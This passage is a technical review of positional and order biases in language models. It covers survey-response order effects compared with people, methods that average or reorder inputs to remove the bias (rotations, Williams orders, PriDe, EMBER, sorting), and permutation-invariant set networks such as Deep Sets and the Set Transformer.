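*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 271 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, drawing 50 answers per question with the options in their original order and 50 with the order reversed. The study had no human group, so it took the shift expected of people from earlier survey research. Three models shifted in that direction, all of them base versions of Llama 2, which are trained only to continue text. Four shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and two showed no significant shift.

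Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, examined what remains of a model's answers after order effects are averaged out. They put 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A. The bias persisted when A was no longer at the top of the list, so it differs from human primacy.

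They then averaged each model's answers over all orders of the options, or over a sample when there were too many. The base models' averages were close to uniform on every question. For example, a model that gives the letter A a probability of 70% whatever the question would say yes to having given birth in the past year 70% of the time when "yes" is A and 30% when "no" is A, which averages to 50%. This average shows only that the content of the options had no influence, although it could be mistaken for a balanced opinion. Content does influence people's answers. Averaging the two groups from 1984 would still leave honesty far ahead of neatness, which about 7% chose with either card.

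Models tuned to follow instructions gave less uniform answers, but these weren't consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but even its averaged answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The main prompts didn't describe a person to imitate, so the result is weaker evidence about models asked to answer as a specified respondent.

Near-uniform answers undermine a common way of judging whom a model represents, because a model that gives them will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models best matched Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups had the most evenly spread answers in the survey used in that study.

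### Newer models

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, asking each question 25 times with the answer options in each order. Every model chose the option that originally came first more often when it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to about 2,000%. Each option kept its number when it moved, so a preference for certain numbers can't explain the increase.

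Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers in both orders on 69% of the questions, and Llama 3.3 70B on 50%. The smallest Llama model never did. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* also found that simulated members of demographic groups preferred later options. Reversing the answer options shifted their average answers by about 0.20 on a normalised scale. The shift appeared both when prompts described the group and when fine-tuning had taught the model the group's opinions, so it probably came from the small underlying model.

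Other models favour different positions, so they can't all match a single human pattern. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), five models picked the funniest of ten cards. DeepSeek's picks clustered on the third card, Grok favoured the last, and Claude leaned slightly towards the early ones.

Most of these studies compare models with earlier findings about people, but a few test both on the same task. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, had people and five open models rate how offensive some texts were and classify the emotions in others, under several versions of the instructions. Changing the set of labels shifted the answers of both people and models, but reversing the order of the labels shifted people's answers less than the models'. The study used answers from ten people for each text and version, compared with 100 model answers. The smaller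 human sample is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would normally make people look less stable.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares models with about 600 people from an earlier study by Cao and colleagues. The task was to make judgments about men and women in three professions, with the man first in some versions and the woman first in others. The table gives the share of variation each effect explains, excluding variation due to the other effects.

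| | Order | Order, depending on profession |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.6% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.9% | 37.7% |

Neither human effect was statistically significant, while all four model effects were. The percentages exaggerate the contrast if repeated runs of one model vary less than 600 different people do. Suppose order moves the average rating by five points on a 100-point scale for both people and the model. Order would explain 1.5% of the variation in people's ratings if their standard deviation within each order were 20 points, but 20% of the variation in the model's ratings if theirs were five.

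These studies mostly support the conclusion from 2023. Many models still respond to order more strongly than people do, or in a different direction, although some larger models are now fairly stable on survey questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are well behind the current frontier, but progress alone may not solve the problem. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths studied the order of evidence instead of answer options in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, and found that newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors.

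### Do similar curves have similar causes?

Less educated survey respondents and smaller models both tend to show larger order effects. Any slight bias towards a position changes more answers when preferences are weak, whether the bias comes from hurried reading or from the causal mask. The similarity therefore doesn't establish that small models satisfice (settle for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one).

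Satisficing also means ending a search at the first acceptable option. A model that answers directly has processed every option before it produces its first token, so it can't save computation by skipping the last ones. A model that writes out its reasoning could stop early, by discussing the options in turn until it reaches an acceptable one. If it does, its reasoning should get shorter when an acceptable option moves to the top.

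People and models can show the same bias in different ways. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), both made repeated choices and learned from the outcomes. Both showed recency, but the models reacted mainly to the latest outcome, while people's sensitivity to a rare event rose and fell over many later trials. Measuring only the immediate reaction would have missed this difference.

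*Fragile Preferences* reports a more serious mismatch with human behavior. The order of options could lead models to choose one that was strictly worse than another, which the paper says researchers have not documented in people. Satisficing can explain why someone accepts a good enough option, but a simulated shopper that picks the more expensive of two identical products because of its place in the list is a poor guide to real shoppers.

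### Should simulated respondents have order effects?

The case for human-like order effects is strongest when the goal is to predict the result of a particular questionnaire. The 1984 respondents chose good manners 16 points more often when it came first on the card. A simulation that gave the same total for both cards would miss this, even if it captured people's underlying values perfectly. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI changes the messages it passes on, similarly treats any effect of answer order as part of real-world communication. It lists answers from positive to negative, as most questionnaires do. Reversing the list changed its summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584.

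Some evidence also suggests that simulations can predict reactions to a survey's design. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which simulations forecast the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. But a model could predict how people respond to a new argument and still get the effect of answer order wrong.

If the goal is to learn what people think, order effects are errors in the human data too, so copying them makes little sense. A model's bias can also bring its totals closer to the survey's by accident. Suppose 60% of respondents choose the first option. A model that ignores the content and picks the first option 60% of the time matches that total, but it will fail when someone rewrites the options or asks about a subgroup.

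Some researchers present rating scales in both orders to balance out a model's preference for one end. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) does this, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* flips the scale for half of its simulated answers. Balancing the order doesn't make the answers valid, however. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) randomized the order of whole questions for simulated Koreans, and the average error against a real survey fell from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, but the simulation still overestimated and underestimated the same items. For short-form video, the simulated rate was 60.1%, compared with 69.8% in the survey.

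Most simulations don't distinguish the order in which the simulated respondent sees the options from the order in which the prompt lists them for the model. A better specification separates the two, because the respondent's order is part of the survey and may legitimately affect the prediction, while the prompt's order should not.

As with search ranks, a researcher can state the order that matters in the prompt, which here is the order on the card shown to respondents. The prompt could list the 13 qualities in any order, each with its card position, such as first for "good manners" and last for "good student". The predictions should change when the stated positions change, and the researcher could compare that change with the results of a split-ballot experiment. The researcher could also state in the prompt that an interviewer reads the list aloud. A model that has learned how people answer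 surveys should then shift its prediction towards the end of the list, while one that only favours the first line of its prompt would not be expected to.

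## Can combining several orders remove the dependence?

A developer who can't change a model can still run it on several orders of the same input and combine the outputs. Suppose a model judges which of two answers, X and Y, is better. It gives X a probability of 0.8 when X comes first and 0.4 when X comes second. The average is 0.6, so X wins. Submitting the answers in the opposite order triggers the same two runs, so the average is still 0.6.

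### Averaging over every order

Symmetrization extends this to any number of elements. If a model $f$ gives each element a score, its symmetrized version is

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\pi^{-1}f(\pi x).$$

Each run reads the list in a different order $\pi x$. Then $\pi^{-1}$ moves the scores back, so that all the scores for Paris line up before the program averages them. To see that the result is equivariant, reorder the input by some $\sigma$ and write $\rho$ for $\pi\sigma$, so that $\pi^{-1}=\sigma\rho^{-1}$:

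$$\bar f(\sigma x)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\pi^{-1}f(\pi\sigma x)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\rho}\sigma\rho^{-1}f(\rho x)=\sigma\bar f(x).$$

As $\pi$ ranges over all $n!$ permutations, $\rho$ does too, so both sums contain the same terms. The proof works for any deterministic $f$, however biased.

For a judge of two answers, the full average takes only two runs. It also cancels the constant bonus described earlier, because a judge that scores the answers x and y and adds b to whichever comes first gives them averages of x + b/2 and y + b/2. If the judge reports only its verdict, there are no scores to average. In the example, it picks X in one order and Y in the other, so the program can only declare a tie. As the number of elements n grows, running all n! orders soon takes too much compute.

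### Log loss and accuracy

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, so it punishes confident mistakes. If X is the better answer, the judge's log loss is 0.22 when X comes first and 0.92 when X comes second, which averages 0.57. The loss of the averaged probability is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Averaging can never do worse than this comparison, because the negative logarithm curves upwards. Jensen's inequality then gives

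$$-\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(-\log p_k\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the right answer in the k-th order. This holds for any set of orders, including a small sample. But the guarantee is relative to the average over those orders, and one lucky order can still beat it, as the 0.22 shows.

Averaging over all orders does not guarantee accuracy, because it makes the answer to each question either always right or always wrong. The judge is right in one of the two orders, but the averaged judge always picks X. Averaging therefore raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if X is the better answer and lowers it to 0% if Y is.

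Chlon and colleagues found that averaging over orders of the worked examples lowered loss without changing accuracy much. On MMLU, averaging 16 orders lowered the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212, and accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could be chance. On multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, averaging eight orders lowered the loss from 1.54 to 1.49, but accuracy stayed at about 43%.

Averaging over several orders of the answer options can bring larger gains. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, averaged models' probabilities over four orders of the options on 1,200 questions. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.8% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 67.4% to 71.2% for one with 1.7 billion. The averaged probabilities were also better calibrated. The smaller model's mean confidence fell from 68% to 58%, much closer to its accuracy.

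### The Bayesian argument for averaging

Chlon and colleagues give a theoretical reason to average. If the examples are exchangeable, an ideal Bayesian prediction $b$ depends only on their contents. A real model gives a different prediction $q_\pi$ for each order. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$ is the extra log loss to expect from using $q$ when $b$ is correct. With $\bar q$ as the average prediction, they prove that

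$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

The left side is the expected error from using one randomly chosen order, and J is the part that averaging removes. Suppose the ideal probability for X in the judge example is 0.9. The error is then 0.294 on average for one random order and 0.226 for the averaged prediction, so J is 0.067. Averaging removes less than a quarter of the error because the judge gives X too low a probability in both orders.

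The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the average is close to the Bayesian answer. A model that makes the same mistake in every order has J = 0 and gains nothing from averaging. How close the average comes has to be tested, and Chlon and colleagues' direct evidence comes from simple synthetic tasks, such as predicting biased coin flips.

The argument also holds only if every averaged order preserves the task, so it doesn't apply to examples from a changing process. And the comparison is with an order drawn from the same pool, so a developer who has found an unusually good order on practice questions may do better by keeping it.

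### Rotations

The usual way to save runs is to rotate the list. The rotations of ABCD are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option appears in each position once, so a constant bonus for a position or a letter cancels, and n options take n runs instead of n!. However, the 24 possible orders of four options form six groups of rotations, and the average is the same for every starting order within a group but can differ between groups. A user who starts from ACBD instead of ABCD averages over a different group and may get a different answer.

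Khan and colleagues measured the order dependence that remains after averaging by comparing the average over rotations of the original order with the average over rotations of the reversed order. The two averages led to different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, identify one order effect that averaging over rotations can't remove. For example, with three options, the probability of A might start at 0.2 and rise by 0.1 for each of these statements that is true: A comes before B, B comes before C, C comes before A. Two statements are true in ABC, BCA and CAB, so A's probability is 0.4. Only one is true in the reversed orders CBA, ACB and BAC, so it is 0.3. Averaging over rotations therefore gives 0.4 or 0.3 depending on the starting order, while the average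 over all six orders is 0.35.

A tester who only rotates the options would see 0.4 three times and conclude that order has no effect. Yuan and Yuan prove more generally that the variation a test reveals over a set of orders and the variation that remains after averaging over the same set add up, on average, to the total variation. A rotation test therefore misses exactly the variation that rotation averaging does not remove.

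Including the reverse of each order removes such cycles. For an even number of options, a Williams square (a design from 1949) does this without extra runs. For four options, the orders can be ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each option appears once in each position, the reverse of every order is in the set, and all pairs of options are neighbours equally often. An odd number of options needs twice as many runs for the same balance. The result still isn't exactly invariant, since four runs cover only four of the 24 possible orders, but the remaining effects tend to be smaller.

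Yuan and Yuan compared these designs on six-option MMLU-Pro questions, using six runs each. "Variation left" is the share of the order-related variance in the model's probabilities that remains after averaging.

| Model | Variation left, random orders | Variation left, rotations | Variation left, Williams | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, rotations | Accuracy, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
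| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 64.0% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% | 69.8% | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 38.9% | 47.6% | 49.6% |

On all seven models Yuan and Yuan tested, Williams orders left less variation than rotations, and the rate of flips between starting orders was 4 to 8 percentage points lower. The effect on accuracy is less certain, because the average advantage of 0.69 points missed the significance threshold they had set in advance.

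They also tested five judges that chose the best of four answers. With only two runs, reversing the list gave fewer flips than rotating it by one place for all five judges. Greater stability didn't always make the judges much more accurate. On the comparisons where order mattered, switching from rotations to Williams orders cut Llama 3.1's flip rate from 23.5% to 19.7% but raised its accuracy by only 0.06 points.

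### Random samples

A program can also shuffle the list K times and average the model's probabilities. With independent shuffles, the variance of the average falls as 1/K, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs. If the probability of Paris has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, the average over four random orders has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average over 16 has a standard deviation of 0.05.

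Liu and colleagues describe an average over randomly shuffled orders as order-invariant only in expectation. The input order doesn't affect how likely each result is, but two requests with the same items can still get different answers because their shuffles differ. Random sampling works with any number of runs, so it is practical for lists too long to run in every rotation.

For long lists, Liu and colleagues also tested a method that first scores each option on its own, then rotates only a shortlist of the most probable ones. If the shortlist has two options, the rotations cover both orders, which removes the order dependence completely. With three or more, some dependence can remain. The method also adds delay because the rotations can't start until the shortlist is finished.

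The early runs usually help most. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the smaller model gained 5.3 points from using four orders, and 3.5 of those came from adding the second. They also simulated storing the weights in 6 bits instead of 16, which reduces the data read per run to 39%. Two runs at 6 bits therefore read less data than one at 16, and they were 4.1 points more accurate for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger.

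### Votes, ties and free text

A majority vote needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities. A vote over all n! orders is exactly invariant to input order if the program breaks ties by content. Ties are common with few runs, and when a model compares two answers in both orders, a tie occurs whenever its verdict changes with the order.

Voting also ignores the model's confidence. If three orders give X probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05 against a single rival, X wins the vote two to one even though its average probability is only 0.36. Khan and colleagues found voting and averaging about equally accurate over four rotations, but voting left slightly more flips. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities left the fewest flips. In the judge example, that method gives X 0.62 instead of 0.60, after rescaling the two results to add up to one.

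Free text is harder to combine because summaries can't be averaged and rarely match word for word. A program with access to the model's next-token probabilities could generate a single text by averaging them over the orders at each step, picking a token and appending it to every copy of the prompt. This is exactly invariant if it covers all n! orders and always picks the most probable token, but every token then requires n! runs. Extracting a short final answer from each text and voting on those answers takes less computation. Another model could merge several drafts, but it would also receive them in some order, and in Facet-Probe a step that reconciled several passes made answers less stable.

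### Estimating the bias once with PriDe

PriDe, the method from Zheng and colleagues, avoids repeated runs on most questions. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for that letter times its belief in the option's content:

$$P(\text{letter } i)\;\propto\;\text{preference}_i\times\text{belief}(\text{option at } i).$$

PriDe first runs all rotations on a small share of the questions, such as 5%. For each letter, it averages the logarithm of the letter's probability over the rotations. Each option appears under each letter once, so the options' contents contribute equally to every letter's average, and the averages differ only because of the model's preference for certain letters. PriDe averages these preferences over the sampled questions. It then runs each remaining question once, divides each letter's probability by the letter's estimated preference,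 and rescales the results. With four options and a 5% sample, the method averages 1.15 runs per question, and it needs no answer key.

Suppose the two answers in the judge example are labeled A and B in the order they appear. A gets 0.8 in the first order and 0.6 in the second, and B gets 0.2 and 0.4. The estimated preferences are 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B, and dividing by them gives X a probability of 0.62 in both orders. But PriDe normally uses preferences estimated from other questions. If those were 0.6 and 0.4, X would get 0.73 in one order and 0.50 in the other. These are closer together than the original 0.8 and 0.4, but not equal.

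Zheng and colleagues found that, on average across their 20 models, PriDe reduced the skew between letters more than using the same small number of extra runs to rotate some of the questions. Its estimates were stable whether they were based on 2% or 20% of the questions. They also transferred between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

Later results are mixed. In Yuan and Yuan's tests, PriDe was more accurate than a single run on five of seven models, but less accurate than every method that used six runs. With Gemma-4-31B, PriDe scored 70.8% and Williams orders scored 76.5%. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of correction did little for decision models.

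*Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks* (Jiao, Huang and Zhang, 2026) states as a theorem that PriDe cannot make a biased model equivariant, which is too strong as a general statement. If a model's probabilities were exactly a fixed preference times a belief about content, PriDe could divide by the preference to recover the belief and remove all order dependence. Real models don't fit that formula exactly, so in practice PriDe reduces the dependence without eliminating it.

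Reports differ on how much it helps in the worst order. Jiao and colleagues report that it raised Llama 2 7B's worst-order accuracy on MMLU from about 9% to 32%, while the earlier test by Zong and colleagues found a gain of one point for Llama 2 13B. The difference in model size seems unlikely to explain such a gap.

### Finding a central ranking

When the output is a ranking, a program can shuffle the input list, ask the model to rank it, repeat this several times, and then look for the ranking that disagrees least overall with the model's rankings. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this permutation self-consistency in *Found in the Middle*. They usually use 20 shuffles and measure disagreement by Kendall distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order.

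Suppose three runs return ABC, BAC and ACB. ABC differs from each of the other two in the order of one pair, so its total distance is 2. The total is 3 for BAC and for ACB and higher for the remaining rankings, so ABC is the central ranking. Ties are possible too. If the runs return ABC, BCA and CAB, each has a total distance of 4, and the program must use another rule to choose. Finding the central ranking is hard in general for long lists, but fast exact and approximate algorithms exist.

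The method improved results for all 21 combinations of model and sorting task that Tang and colleagues tried. When GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, the correlation between its order and the correct one rose from 0.84 to 0.90. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.35 to 0.53. On search results, the method helped in 13 of 16 combinations. GPT-4's score for reranking 20 passages from a strong search system rose from 72.0 to 78.5 out of 100 on one test set. RankVicuna gained little or got slightly worse, probably because its training had already included shuffled lists.

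On average, five runs gave about two thirds of the improvement that 20 runs gave. The runs can happen in parallel, so the method adds more computation than delay. Combining orders doesn't always help, and Du later found that a list's instability did not reliably predict whether combining more orders would improve its ranking.

Tang and colleagues also prove that the central ranking approaches the true one as the number of runs grows. They assume that each run puts some of the items in the right relative order and arranges the rest at random. Each pair is then more likely to be ordered correctly than incorrectly, so the errors cancel over many runs. The assumption fails if a model misjudges a passage whatever the input order, and extra runs will then only make the wrong ranking more stable.

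### Choosing one standard order

Canonicalization needs only one run. Before the model reads the elements, the program sorts them into a standard order based on their content, such as alphabetical order. If $c(x)$ is the sorted list, then $c(\pi x)=c(x)$ for every permutation $\pi$, so the model gets the same prompt whatever order the user chose. The program then reports the chosen option's content or maps the scores back to the original positions.

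Sorting hides the model's position bias from the user but doesn't remove it. If the model favours the first option, alphabetical sorting gives an advantage to products whose names begin with A, and a seller could exploit that by renaming a product. Sorting by less than the full content can also produce ties. If the four cities are sorted by length, Paris ties with any other five-letter city, and a program that keeps tied items in their input order depends on that order again. Comparing the full text solves this, since only identical items can then tie.

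A more basic drawback is that a small change in content can reorder the items and abruptly change the answer. Alphabetically, the cities are Budapest, Heidelberg, Paris and Zurich. If someone rewrites "Zurich" as "City of Zurich", it moves to second place, Heidelberg moves to third and Paris to fourth. The answer may then change because of the new positions, even if the rewording alone would have made no difference. The full average over orders avoids changes caused by reordering because it includes every arrangement.

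Sorting can also make averages over a subset of orders fully independent of the input order. If a program sorts the list first and then always uses the same four rotations or the same 20 shuffles of the sorted list, every user gets the same combined result. This keeps much of the benefit of averaging and takes only four or 20 runs, although the jumps can still occur in a weaker form.

### Learning the order with EMBER

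Jiao and colleagues train a small network, EMBER, to choose an order that suits the language model. EMBER reads the question and options without position encoding, scores each of the n! orders, and passes the options in the top-scoring order to the language model, which stays unchanged. The combination is equivariant if EMBER picks the same arrangement of the options whatever order they come in.

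Two orders with equal top scores would break this, so the training objective penalizes scores that are too close together. Without the penalty, Llama 2 7B averaged 39.1% on MMLU, but its worst-order accuracy was only 12.9%. With it, the figures were 39.5% and 39.4%. The table shows results on ARC-Challenge, with worst-order accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Unchanged | PriDe | EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
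| Llama 2 7B | 43.3% (10.4%) | 46.4% (38.2%) | 47.8% (47.7%) |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 54.4% (34.0%) | 55.3% (47.9%) | 57.4% (57.4%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1% (42.8%) | 64.1% (57.1%) | 64.8% (64.8%) |

The comparison of ordinary accuracy favours EMBER, because it trains on the right answers and PriDe doesn't use them. Jiao and colleagues also found that EMBER tends to move the correct option to letters where the language model performs well. EMBER can only do this if it can partly identify the correct option, so some of the gain may come from what EMBER itself learned about the benchmark. EMBER is also limited to short lists because it scores all n! orders, even though the language model runs only once.

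### Exactness and cost

The table compares the methods for a question with four options, or a list of four items in the case of central rankings.

| Method | Runs of the language model | Effect of the input order |
|---|---|---|
| Average or vote over all orders | 24 | None |
| Rotations or Williams orders | 4 | None within a group of four orders, reduced between groups |
| Random orders | Any number | Reduced |
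| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 on average | Reduced |
| Central ranking of random orders | Usually 20 | Reduced |
| Sorting by full content | 1 | None |
| EMBER | 1, plus a small network | None unless scores tie |

The entries marked "none" assume that the model returns the same output for the same prompt. When a commercial model doesn't, sorting removes the effect of order but not the random variation. A program that averages over orders should add the probabilities in a fixed order based on content, so that rounding errors don't make the result of a near-tie depend on input order.

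## What do networks built for sets guarantee?

Averaging over orders works with any model but can take many runs. A network designed for sets needs only one run, because it gives the same output for any order of its input elements. Researchers developed these networks for data such as 3D point clouds, where the elements have no natural order.

### Encode, add, decode

Deep Sets, the design that Zaheer and colleagues introduced, computes

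$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)\Big).$$

One network, φ, turns each element into a vector independently of the others. The vectors are then summed, and a second network, ρ, turns the total into the output. Reordering the elements only reorders the terms of the sum, so the total stays the same. Since the total is ρ's only input, the output is also invariant to order.

Variance fits this form. Let φ(x) = (1, x, x²). For the numbers 2, 5 and 11, the vectors add up to (3, 18, 150), whose entries are the count, the sum and the sum of squares. ρ then computes the variance as 150/3 − (18/3)² = 14.

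Zaheer and colleagues prove that many other functions have this form too. In one version of their theorem, the elements come from a countable collection, such as all possible strings of text, and every invariant function has this form if no element repeats. They number the possible elements, encode element c as $4^{-c}$, and add the codes, so the base-4 digits of the sum show which elements are present. For example, a set of elements 1 and 3 gives 0.101 in base 4.

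Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, object that such encodings are highly discontinuous, so neural networks can't represent them. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so in standard double-precision arithmetic, adding element 28 to a set that contains element 1 leaves the total unchanged.

The other, more practical version covers continuous functions of a fixed number M of elements, each a number between 0 and 1, and uses φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, x^M). Suppose M is 2, the sum is 0.7 and the sum of squares is 0.29. The product of the two numbers must be (0.7² − 0.29)/2 = 0.1, so they are the roots of t² − 0.7t + 0.1, which are 0.2 and 0.5. The totals determine the elements, so ρ can compute any function of them that ignores their order.

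### How long must the summed vector be?

That construction uses M + 1 totals. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that M totals are enough, and that some continuous functions, including the maximum, cannot be represented with fewer.

To see why, suppose ρ can compute the maximum from the total, and take two sets of M numbers with equal totals. Their maxima must be equal. If we replace the maximum in both sets with the same very small number, both totals change by the same amount and remain equal. The new maxima, which were the second-largest elements, must therefore be equal too. Repeating this shows that the two sets are identical, so different sets always have different totals. This requires the total to have at least M dimensions, because any continuous function from M dimensions to fewer gives some different inputs the same output.

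Approximating the maximum is much easier. In a follow-up, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, discuss the formula

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_M)\approx\frac1a\ln\sum_i e^{ax_i},$$

which needs only one total and is too high by at most ln(M)/a. With a = 1, it gives 11.003 for 2, 5 and 11. But other functions are hard even to approximate. For three numbers between −1 and 1, consider the largest minus the middle plus the smallest. With only two totals, the worst-case error is at least 1, no better than always answering 0.

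In practice, larger sets can need longer vectors. When Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to predict the median of a set, longer vectors reduced the error up to a certain length, which grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set. That length was below M, because the networks only had to estimate medians for the kinds of data they had trained on. A vector of length M guarantees that a suitable φ and ρ exist, but not that training will find them. (These results are for elements that are single numbers. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (2026) proves lower bounds for elements that are vectors.)

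### Layers with one output per element

Scoring answer options requires an output for each option, so the layers have to be equivariant. An ordinary linear layer multiplies the list of elements by a matrix Θ, whose entry $\Theta_{ij}$ is the effect of element j on output i. If the layer is equivariant, this effect must stay the same when both positions move:

$$\Theta_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}=\Theta_{ij}\quad\text{for every permutation }\pi.$$

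A permutation can move any position to any other, so all the diagonal entries are equal. It can also move any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the remaining entries are equal too. That leaves

$$\Theta=\lambda I+\gamma\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is a matrix of ones. Each output is λ times its own element plus γ times the sum of all elements. With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the layer computes

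$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1\\1&3&1\\1&1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\5\\11\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}22\\28\\40\end{pmatrix},$$

and for the order (11, 2, 5) it gives (40, 22, 28). Subtracting the average of three numbers is the case λ = 1 and γ = −1/3.

An unrestricted layer for 100 numbers has 10,000 weights, while this one has only two, λ and γ, for a list of any length. If the elements are vectors, λ and γ become matrices. Stacking these layers preserves equivariance, because if g and h are equivariant, then h(g(πx)) = h(πg(x)) = πh(g(x)).

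Zaheer and colleagues tested a network with three equivariant layers on sets of 16 photographs of faces. Fifteen faces in each set shared two attributes, and the odd one had neither. The network learned from examples of odd faces, without being told the attributes, and found the odd face in 75% of new sets. A baseline without the equivariant layers found it in 6.3%, the rate expected from guessing.

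The baseline had little chance, however. It pooled the faces before choosing a position, and pooling removes the information about which face was where. The comparison shows that the task needs equivariance rather than invariance, but not that equivariant networks beat ordinary networks that read the faces in order. Another of their experiments did include order-sensitive networks. After training on sums of up to ten digits, Deep Sets was far more accurate on longer lists than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one at a time. (Addition is an ideal task for a design that adds.)

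### Attention between elements

In the basic form of Deep Sets, φ processes each element separately. Wagstaff and colleagues give the example of judging whether a set of ingredients goes together. φ can encode garlic and vanilla, but not the fact that they clash, so ρ has to compute that from the sum of the encodings.

*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee et al., 2018) addresses this with attention, which compares elements in pairs. The network omits the position encoding and the causal mask. To prove that one attention layer is equivariant, let the rows of $X$ be the elements, and let $Q=XW_Q$, $K=XW_K$ and $V=XW_V$ be their queries, keys and values. The layer outputs $AV$, where the weights $A$ are computed by scaling $QK^\top$ and applying softmax to each row.

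Now let the matrix $P$ reorder the rows of $X$. The queries, keys and values become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, and the table of matches becomes $PQK^\top P^\top$, with its rows and columns reordered in the same way. Softmax treats all entries of a row alike, so the weights become $PAP^\top$. Since $P^\top P=I$, the new output is

$$(PAP^\top)(PV)=PAV,$$

which is the old output with its rows reordered.

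To get a single output for the whole set, the Set Transformer uses a learned query, called a seed, that doesn't belong to any element. If $s$ is the seed, the pooled vector is

$$y=\sum_j a_jv_j,$$

where softmax turns the matches between $s$ and the elements' keys into the weights $a_j$.

Reordering the elements moves each weight together with its value, so the sum is unchanged and the output is invariant.

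Comparing every element with every other takes a million comparisons for 1,000 elements. To reduce this computation, Lee and colleagues add a small set of learned vectors called inducing points. Each inducing point attends to the elements and produces a summary, and the elements then attend to the summaries. With 16 inducing points, this takes 2 × 16 × 1,000 = 32,000 comparisons. The summaries are invariant for the same reason as the pooled vector, so the whole layer remains equivariant.

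Lee and colleagues tested the design by having networks count how many different characters appeared in a set of six to ten handwritten ones. The test characters came from classes the networks had not seen in training. The table shows how often the count was right.

| | Averaging | Pooling with a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Elements encoded separately | 43.8% | 45.7% |
| Attention between elements | 56.6% | 60.4% |

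Most of the gain came from letting the elements attend to each other, which makes sense because the task depends on whether two images show the same character. In classifying 3D objects, the advantage depended on the number of points. With 100 points, the Set Transformer with inducing points scored 84.5%, compared with 79.5% for separate encoding and simple pooling. With 5,000 points, it scored 87.8% and the simpler network scored 89.3%.

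### Janossy pooling

*Janossy Pooling* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018) connects these designs with averaging over orders. In its full form, Janossy pooling averages the outputs of an order-sensitive network over all orderings of the input and passes the average to ρ. Unlike averaging applied to a fixed model, this averaging also happens during training, so the network can adapt to it.

The order-sensitive network can avoid n! runs by reading only k elements at a time, in every possible selection and order. For ten elements, that takes 10 runs if k is 1, 90 if k is 2, and 720 if k is 3. Deep Sets is the case k = 1, and Wagstaff and colleagues describe attention as a variant of k = 2.

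Variance shows what a larger k adds. It is also an average over pairs:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

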